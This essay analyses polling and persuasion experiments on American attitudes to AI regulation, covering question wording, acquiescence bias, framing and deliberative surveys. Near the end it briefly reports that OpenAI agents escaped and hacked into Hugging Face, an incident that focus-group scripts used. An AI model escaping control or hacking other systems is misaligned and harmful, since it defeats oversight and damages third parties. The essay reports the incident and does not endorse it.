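In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams, which named no client for the poll, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Three months earlier, when the choice was between safeguards and a ban, voters had preferred safeguards by 66% to 21%.

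If both polls are roughly right about the same electorate, many people must both prefer safeguards and support the bill. Even if everyone who preferred the ban in June (21%) and everyone who was unsure (13%) supported the bill in September, they would account for only 34 points of its 68% support. The other 34 points would have to come from the 66% who preferred safeguards, so at least half of that group must have supported the bill too.

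People asked to support or oppose a bill probably compare it with the present situation, in which the federal government has few binding rules for advanced AI. In the June survey, 63% chose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation, which is not far from 68%.

The bill is also milder than "ban" suggests. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules. A voter who wants safety standards could see the pause as a way to get them. The ban in the June survey would stop anyone from building a more powerful system until research had proved it safe, which might take far longer. The bill's permanent ban covers only AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down, and most voters would see little reason to want such AI.

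Both results therefore reflect the views of the same voters, but neither gives the percentage who want a ban above all else. The June figure of 21% comes closest. A pollster could find out what the bill's supporters want most by asking whether they would still favour a pause if Congress passed safety rules first.

### Statements to agree with

Three of the highest figures in the June survey come from questions that asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control it.

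Agreeing was the pro-control answer each time, so acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements, would have raised all three figures. Researchers can measure this bias by reversing a statement for some respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) re-examined an experiment of this kind that the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts ran in 2020. Respondents saw, at random, either the claim "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or a version saying that he "DID NOT". Without acquiescence bias, the percentage who called the first statement true would match the percentage who called the second one false. Across such claims, the two percentages differed by about 15 points on average.

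Hill and Roberts found the same problem with opinions. In their survey, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose. When the statement was that candidates need not accept it, only 52% disagreed.

Cruz and colleagues became suspicious of the data because of a coding error. The survey platform had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and the original analysis treated this as a very low level of education. Once they removed those 14 people, the respondents most prone to agree were those who claimed a postgraduate degree, the opposite of what decades of earlier research had found.

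Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025, on the same platform and on a better survey panel. The gap between opposite versions of the question was about 12 points on the original platform and 5 on the better panel, where education made no difference. They conclude that the strange result came from careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. If so, much of the apparent human tendency to agree comes from people who click through surveys for money.

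This matters for the off switch because the original platform now belongs to Cint, the company that supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but Cruz and colleagues found that such checks do not fully solve the problem. The institute also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, with similar results. That is reassuring about the sample, but both surveys used the same wording, so the comparison can't rule out wording bias.

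If the tendency to agree raises support in one version as much as it lowers it in the reversed version, the true figure is halfway between the two, which allows a rough correction. With a 12-point gap, support for an off switch would be about 6 points too high, and the corrected figure would be 80% instead of 86%. With a gap as large as the one for the election statement, 28 points, the correction would be 14 points, and the lowest of the three figures would fall from 82% to 68%, still about two-thirds in favour. This larger correction is probably too harsh, since the tendency to agree can add little support where nearly everyone already agrees.

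Vagueness seems a bigger problem to me than acquiescence would be if one took the figures as support for a particular law.

The statement about an off switch did not specify how one would work. The AI Policy Institute itself explains that the term could cover controlling specialised chips, cutting off access to a model, or shutting down the power in a data centre. Companies and users might object to some of these much more than to others. The statement about losing control asserts that the risk is serious before mentioning Congress, so someone who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

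### Reasons inside the question

A question can also supply a reason to answer one way. In a British experiment, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about the European Convention on Human Rights. Of those asked neutrally, 20% wanted the United Kingdom to leave and 48% wanted it to stay. In another group, 38% agreed that the country should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", and in the third, 61% agreed that it should remain so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights. The reasons appeared to add 18 points to support for leaving and 13 to support for staying, but some of this must come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, since only the neutral question avoided the agree/disagree format.

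Campaigners on both sides of the American dispute over state AI laws have used poll questions that include a reason to agree. In the *National Tracking Poll* published in November 2025 by TechNet, a technology industry group, 69% of voters considered a single national standard important so that AI start-ups could compete against bigger companies. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, 70% said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because doing so could weaken protections for children online. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the proposed ban on state laws.

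Polls on who should regulate AI can seem to contradict each other. TechNet (2025) reported that 75% of Americans wanted a single national AI policy, while the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reported that Americans rejected blocking state AI laws by 3 to 1. The June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey suggests how both could be right. Half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. Voters who favor state regulation until Congress acts could support a national policy in one poll and oppose blocking state laws in the other without contradicting themselves.

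The best experiment on one-sided wording in an AI poll dates from April 2023, soon after technology leaders published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked about a pause. 69% were in favour. After people criticised the question, YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions.

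| What people read before the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

The introduction made little difference, but the test was small. With about 333 people per version, two versions would have to differ by more than roughly 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The introduction might have added 4 or 5 points without YouGov detecting it.

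Support also fell from 69% to 61% between the two polls with the same introduction, a larger change than any between the three versions. The second poll was longer, took place a few days later and asked about several possible causes of human extinction before asking about the pause. Any of these differences might explain the drop.

Later that April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults and found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. That option doesn't explain the whole difference from YouGov's results, because even among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's three versions. More neutral wording may have lowered support a little, as Rethink Priorities suggests,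 but the two organisations also recruited their respondents differently.

Such differences between polls can be large even when the wording is nearly the same. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of respondents favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and got 70%. We cannot safely attribute the 15-point gap to wording alone, because these were two different polls and opinion may have changed as ChatGPT spread.

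### Putting a price on regulation

Many questions about AI regulation do not mention that stricter rules might slow American companies down and help China overtake them. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll question that included this trade-off. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, even at the risk of losing that lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

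Swartz, who works for Change Research and names no outside client, reports similar results from an earlier survey in March 2025. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, so many of the people who chose stricter rules were accepting a drawback that mattered to them.

Other wordings make the choice harder by including a drawback of regulation. In a March 2026 poll paid for by the Napolitan News Service, 1,000 registered voters were asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited government regulation or to impose strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". Although the question gave no drawback for limited regulation, 43% chose it as the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure.

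A 2023 Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts asked a similar question without mentioning China. In that poll, 75% thought "unchecked development of AI" was the bigger risk, and 21% chose government regulation slowing AI down. The mention of China may explain some of the gap between 75% and 43%. But "unchecked" sounds worse than "limited government regulation", and the polls were almost three years apart.

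Mentioning China in a question doesn't always reduce support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, Fox News asked voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or to promoting innovation, and 80% chose protecting the public while 19% chose innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran both polls, using samples from a national voter file.

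The December question and the Napolitan question both mentioned China but got very different results, most likely because the alternatives were worded differently. A "careful approach" implies no requirements for anyone, while "strict government regulations" reminds people of government as well as safety. None of these pollsters randomly varied whether the question mentioned China, so the effect of mentioning it by itself remains unknown.

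### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Even a balanced question about AI is flawed if respondents are thinking of different technologies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tested this with two experiments in a survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019.

In one experiment, respondents saw the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" at random and chose which of ten technologies used it. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, but not for social robots that can interact with humans. In the other experiment, people said whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The term made no detectable difference. About 82% of Americans agreed, so people evidently want careful management of whatever technology they have in mind. Careful management is a mild demand, though,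 and the term might matter more if the question were about a ban or a licence.

A description of AI might change opinions more than the name does. When Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", 9% of people expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a few months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, so people who leaned only slightly towards "good" could say so.

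Two well-known polls from 2025 disagreed about how Americans see AI. Ipsos found that 42% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. To find out why the results differed, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025 for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about.

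Overall, 50% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 20% disagreed. Among the 64% who had thought only about their own lives, for example about finding information or saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses and privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

A poll result can therefore change when more people think about society, even if neither group changes its opinion. If 60% had thought about society instead of 36%, overall agreement would have fallen from about 50% to 43%. Pew's question about concern and the increased use of AI in daily life may make people think about society more often than a statement about products and services does.

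This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to mention lost jobs when an interviewer asks for their reasons. The interviews also don't explain why 41% disagreed with the statement in the Ipsos poll but only 20% disagreed with the same statement in Second Raven's poll. Second Raven also has an interest in the conclusion, since it recommends interviews like its own as a remedy for misleading polls.

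A specific example can change answers too. The consulting firm Slingshot Strategies reports in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* that voters leaned against AI in warfare in general, but when the firm described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported that use than opposed it. Some saw a difference between a machine that analyses information and one that makes the decision.

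### Results that hold under every wording

More Americans want binding rules for advanced AI than want to leave companies alone, and this is the clearest result that holds across these wordings. It appeared even when the question listed arguments against oversight, when it mentioned China, and when the only drawback given was one of regulation. The lead ranged from 70 points (78% to 8%) in the question most favourable to regulation to 10 points (43% to 33%) in the least favourable. A politician who opposed all regulation would be in the minority under any of these wordings, but one who opposed "strict" regulation might be only slightly outnumbered.

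Support for keeping AI under human control, at least as a general aim, also remains after a severe correction for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements. More people supported than opposed a temporary pause in every version of the question, including a 2023 version about a "legally enforced" pause, for which AI Impacts lists 49% support and 25% opposition. But when voters could choose between safeguards and a temporary ban, most chose safeguards.

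Support for banning local data centres is less stable. Respondents preferred a ban by 36 points when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but preferred data centres by 9 points when they came with safeguards. Americans' answers on whether AI does more good than harm depend even more on the question, and pollsters have found clear leads for both views.

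## What arguments and news stories do to opinion

Newspaper articles and speeches can make a longer argument than the sentence or two that fits in a survey question. To test the effects of these longer messages, researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. A single article can noticeably change what people expect AI to do. It usually changes their views on regulation much less, and the effects may not last.

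### How the experiments work

To test whether an article about job losses makes people favour a pause in AI development, researchers can randomly assign some people to read it and others to a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral. Comparing people who have chosen to read such articles with people who haven't would not answer the question, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read them. If the randomly assigned groups are large, they will have about the same mix of ages, parties and previous opinions, so any difference in their later answers must come from the article or from chance.

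The size of the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If 560 out of 1,000 readers support a pause, compared with 500 out of 1,000 in the control group, the article raised support by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. This is a net figure, so it would be the same whether the article led 60 people to support a pause or led 100 to support it and 40 to stop supporting it.

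Most of the texts use emphasis framing, which means they stress either AI's benefits or its dangers. They also contain facts that some readers didn't know. A reader who turns against AI may have remembered an old worry or acquired a new one, and the averages look the same in both cases.

### Larger effects on beliefs than on policy

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of a little over 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described risks in the same areas, such as that students might never learn to write properly. People rated AI's likely effects on these areas and on quality of life from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.4 points and the risks article lowered it by 0.8. On a 7-point question about how important it was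 for the federal government to regulate AI, the risks article raised the average by only 0.2 points, and the benefits article made no detectable difference.

The researchers in this experiment removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the article groups with 829 and 877, so the remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. That can't explain why the two articles moved opinion in opposite directions, since the same rule applied to both groups of readers.

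The length of a message probably affects how much it changes opinion. In an earlier American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), each message was a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 58% without a message, 59% after a sentence about solving the world's problems and 55% after one about the end of humanity.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found an even wider gap between changes in beliefs and changes in policy support. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text, a text on how AI can save energy, or a text on how much energy AI uses. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. On a scale of the same length, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4.2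 points with the favourable text and rose by 5.4 with the unfavourable one. Of these two changes in support, only the rise was statistically significant, on a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed the usual two-sided threshold.

The two experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

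| Text | Beliefs about AI's effects | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits | +7% of the scale | no detectable change |
| AI's risks | −13% | +4% |
| AI saves energy | +10% | −2%, but could be chance |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −15% | +3% |

The gap may exist partly because the belief questions were about what people had just read. Support for regulation also depends on things the texts didn't cover, such as whether people think the government is competent. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity may still not support regulation if they distrust regulators.

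Policy preferences can change substantially when people read a direct reason for the policy. Brodeur and colleagues' favourable text about how AI could make buildings more efficient raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, three-quarters the size of its effect on beliefs.

The unfavourable text also affected opinions on subjects it didn't mention. Readers became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, while the favourable text had no such effect. Both texts lowered readers' ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment, perhaps because reading a few paragraphs showed them how little they had known.

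The largest of these experiments was about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most knew little about the technology. When asked how chatbots work, only 24% of the control group correctly chose prediction over fixed rules or an imitation of the human brain.

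Everyone outside the control group read one version of a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three online petitions. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

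| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |

Here too, the pessimistic statement had about twice as much effect on what people were thinking about as on what they wanted done. Its effect on support for specific policies was weaker still. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. Reading anything about AI and jobs may have made people feel that something should be done, without making them favour one remedy over another. The exception was taxing robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one did.

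The petitions were a harder test of support than the survey questions. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them less willing. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but around 3% went to the website and did so.

These results probably overstate the effect of a real speech, because respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and few people listen to a politician that closely.

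A demonstration may change opinion more than a speech does. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of an AI model doing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for redistribution in general.

Another set of tests, described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), concerned biased AI systems. In three survey experiments, a total of 7,867 American adults either read a short message or went straight to the questions. The messages included appeals to fairness, civil rights and the government's responsibility, as well as the comparison "garbage in, garbage out". The questions about policies, such as independent audits of companies' data, included a warning that some of the policies might mean higher taxes, a cost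 that most polls on AI leave out.

The institute published this work in May 2026 but ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when hardly anyone had much experience with chatbots. The second experiment divided 2,931 people among twelve messages and a control group, or about 225 people per group. Testing each message on five sets of questions produced 60 comparisons, about three of which would look significant by chance alone, so a message that beat the control group on one set of questions may have done so by chance.

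### Who delivers the message

Brodeur and colleagues also randomly attributed their texts to either a scientist or a news outlet, which made little difference. The unfavourable text lowered beliefs about AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The effects of the two sources differed clearly on only one of many outcomes, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

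However, the scientist and journalist versions may have been too similar for a fair test. The news version reported scientists' findings, so readers of both could have been trusting the same experts. But Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness also made no difference, while the content of the message did.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a different approach. American voters judged prominent people's statements about AI without seeing who had made them, so dislike of the speaker could not affect the result. To learn how much the speaker matters, researchers would have to show the same statements to another group with the names attached. A party leader might well matter more than a scientist, because many voters take their cue from party leaders.

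### Hearing both sides

Outside experiments, people may read on the same day that AI is taking jobs and that it is curing diseases. In research published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing messages either together or some time apart. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When time passed between them, most people followed the latest one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who formed a firm opinion as they read were more likely to stick to it. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, the findings suggest that a campaign should communicate early, often and late.

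Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers would predict much of this, because opposing articles bring competing considerations to mind, and people recall these less readily as time passes.

Opposing arguments don't always cancel out completely. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and their optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, a net rise of 4.1. The balanced statement, which combined the arguments from both, raised it by 4.0. The match is partly luck, since each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. But the result suggests that when people hear both sides of the argument about AI and jobs, the pessimistic side has more effect.

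The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic beforehand, and the pessimistic one increased worries about job losses mostly among optimists. One would expect this if people react mainly to arguments they hadn't been thinking about.

In experiments of this kind, researchers choose what people read. When political scientists let participants in a study of health care policy choose their own information over time, the results were very different. People kept the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later messages. If opinions about AI work the same way, people who follow the subject closely could be much harder to persuade than experiments with assigned reading suggest, and the first story they hear could matter a great deal.

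### What remains months later

Most researchers ask their questions immediately after people read the text and never contact them again. Battiston and colleagues reached 2,991 of their respondents again a couple of months later, in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, the groups no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in their support for any specific policy.

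A small effect could have persisted without being detected. If those 2,991 people were split evenly among the four groups, a difference of less than about 5 points between two groups would be hard to tell from chance. The original 6.7-point effect would probably have shown up, but a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points would not. Battiston and colleagues point out that a lot had also happened in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. They also cite research suggesting that the effects of reminders fade faster than those of new information.

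The effects of persuasive conversations also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments, not about AI policy, in which an AI model or a human expert tried to persuade people in a written exchange. Months later, about 14% of the AI's original effect on attitudes remained, and the human experts' effect was no longer detectable. In a related study about donating to charity, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

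News coverage could still change opinion permanently. These experiments tested one message or one conversation, while people may see stories about AI every week for years. In Pew Research Center's polls, the rise in concern that followed the release of ChatGPT has lasted. Constant coverage or people's own experience of the technology may have sustained it, and an experiment with a single article can't separate their effects.

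### Extinction or nearer harms

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about which dangers to emphasise. Some want to warn the public that AI could cause human extinction. Critics reply that such warnings don't persuade people, or that they distract from harms already happening.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public. Their objection is tactical, since they take the danger seriously themselves and several of them work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI rules, including the Seismic Foundation. They say that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience that resembles an AI takeover, but can much more easily imagine a child harmed by a chatbot. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed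 near zero through years of expert warnings and rose only in August 2025, when suicides linked to chatbots were in the news.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

But this ranking didn't measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. A woman who finds the extinction message the least compelling of the four may still be more worried after reading it. A compelling message also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own as a political issue, and they often thought it was their responsibility to retrain. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs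 didn't make people more willing to sign a petition either.

A master's student wrote three articles explaining how advanced AI could lead to disaster and tested them in an experiment with about 1,200 Americans, including a control group that saw no message. One article was purely frightening, one was hopeful and described promising work on reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

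All three articles increased support for a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. The hopeful article increased it at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development.

So warnings of extinction can raise support for restrictions, at least for a few minutes, and frightened readers don't simply refuse to listen. The student cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The articles differed in content as well as mood, so the hopeful one may have worked because it mentioned solutions, regardless of how it made readers feel.

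Opinion can shift further among people who choose to hear about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the danger from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. However, the study had no control group, and an audience whose median estimate was already 50% is hardly typical of the public.

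The way a story is told may matter as much as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who each read a short story about harm from AI. Every story increased readers' concern, but those about an identifiable victim did so more than those that relied on statistics. Warnings of extinction usually involve billions of anonymous victims, which may be one of their weaknesses, though a writer could presumably tell the story of a catastrophe through one person.

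The other objection, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, has been tested more directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. If the objection were right, people who read about catastrophe should have cared less about the immediate harms.

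Headlines about AI catastrophe generally didn't make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harms. In the February experiment, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale, and of its capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the June experiment, the rise was similar for catastrophe but smaller and uncertain for immediate harms. With or without the headlines, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

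One result did suggest distraction. In May, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a 10-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four could be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The drop then narrowly missed the threshold. In June, with a larger sample, they found a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

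These experiments are good evidence that individuals can worry about both. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends presuming that claims of distraction are false. That presumption is too strong for institutions, because parliaments have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators an open question.

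Campaigners can also combine current and catastrophic dangers in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. The scripts began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes and ended with six proposed rules, including safety testing and a "kill switch".

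In the July round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details then emerged about the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, in which they had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident. Conservatives now took the danger seriously, though it had sounded like science fiction to them in July.

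The incident could plausibly explain the change, but Engagious had no control condition, and the August script differed in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The August groups also met two to three weeks later, after more news about AI. A proper test would randomly assign conservatives to hear, on the same day, scripts that differ only in whether they include the incident or the executives' warnings.

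Persuading people of the danger may also have done little to change their views on policy, because participants in July had supported the six rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, which may help explain why a story that horrified many of them had so little visible effect on the national polls that autumn.

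## How opinion changes after briefing and discussion

In most persuasion experiments, people spend a few minutes reading one side of an argument. Other researchers give people background facts and the best arguments from both sides, sometimes let them discuss the issue for a weekend, and then ask what they think. These researchers call the answers considered opinions.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues for bringing a small cross-section of the public together to learn about an issue and discuss it, in order to find out "what the entire public would think under good conditions". Ordinary polls record the answers of people who have had little reason to study the issue, and open consultations attract people who care a great deal about it but aren't representative of the public.

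One objection to relying on briefed opinion is that politicians answer to voters who have not read the briefing and never will, so a rule that 80% of briefed people support could still lose a referendum. Another is that whoever writes the briefing decides which facts matter.

The objection seems right to me as a warning against using considered opinions to predict votes. It is weaker as a defence of ordinary polls, which also report many opinions that respondents did not hold the day before, whereas briefed respondents have at least heard the other side's arguments.

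### The Maryland method

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation puts respondents in the position of a lawmaker. Its 2025 online survey of 1,202 American adults took about 20 minutes, and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* contains the full text.

Respondents first read a briefing on what AI is, its benefits (such as earlier detection of tumours) and its dangers, including the possibility that humans lose control of it. They also read that some experts consider such fears exaggerated. The briefing then described two approaches to regulation. A government can step in after a product has harmed someone, or it can try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

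Respondents then considered a proposal to require any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test run by the government or an approved third party. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text.

| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
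|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, not just react | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can test faster than government | 64% |
| An AI program wrongly accused thousands of fraud | 84% | The law already holds companies liable | 62% |
| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
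| Many AI programs treat some groups worse | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

Finally, respondents reread the proposal, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured or opposed it. The result was 79% in favour and 20% against.

Most people found each argument convincing, so many must have found arguments on both sides convincing. For the first pair in the table, at least 43% found both convincing (83% + 60% − 100%). Zaller and Feldman's theory, in which most people hold considerations on both sides, would predict this. But people can call an argument "somewhat convincing" without agreeing with its conclusion. The share who found an argument "very convincing" separates the two sides better, ranging from 33% to 47% for the arguments in favour and from 19% to 25% for those against.

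Two of the arguments in favour described real people whom an AI program had harmed, an advantage that balanced wording could not remove. These two had the highest "very convincing" ratings of all ten arguments. The arguments against were mostly about principles and incentives. This difference may reflect the real debate. The tests don't exist yet, so nobody can point to a patient who died because a test delayed a useful AI program.

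Although 79% supported the proposal, only 70% rated it above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable". At least 9 percentage points of the support therefore came from people who found it no better than tolerable.

The method's main weakness for studying opinion change is that respondents gave their verdict only once, at the end, so nobody knows what they would have answered without the briefing. Voice of the People, which publishes the Maryland results, sets them beside ordinary polls. In one of these, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. Among those who took a side, support was 77%, close to Maryland's 79%. The two questions are about different things, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the briefing changed opinion much.

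Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* includes one-sentence versions of many of the same questions, without arguments. An easy way to measure the effect of the briefing would be to give a random half of one sample the short versions and the other half the full simulation, then compare their answers.

### The treaty on autonomous weapons

The Program had run a similar survey in February 2024, which Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*. Support for most proposals barely changed over the next year and a half.

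| Proposal | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs that make important decisions before use | 81% | 79% |
| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained their AI | 72% | 74% |
| Require labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
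| Work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

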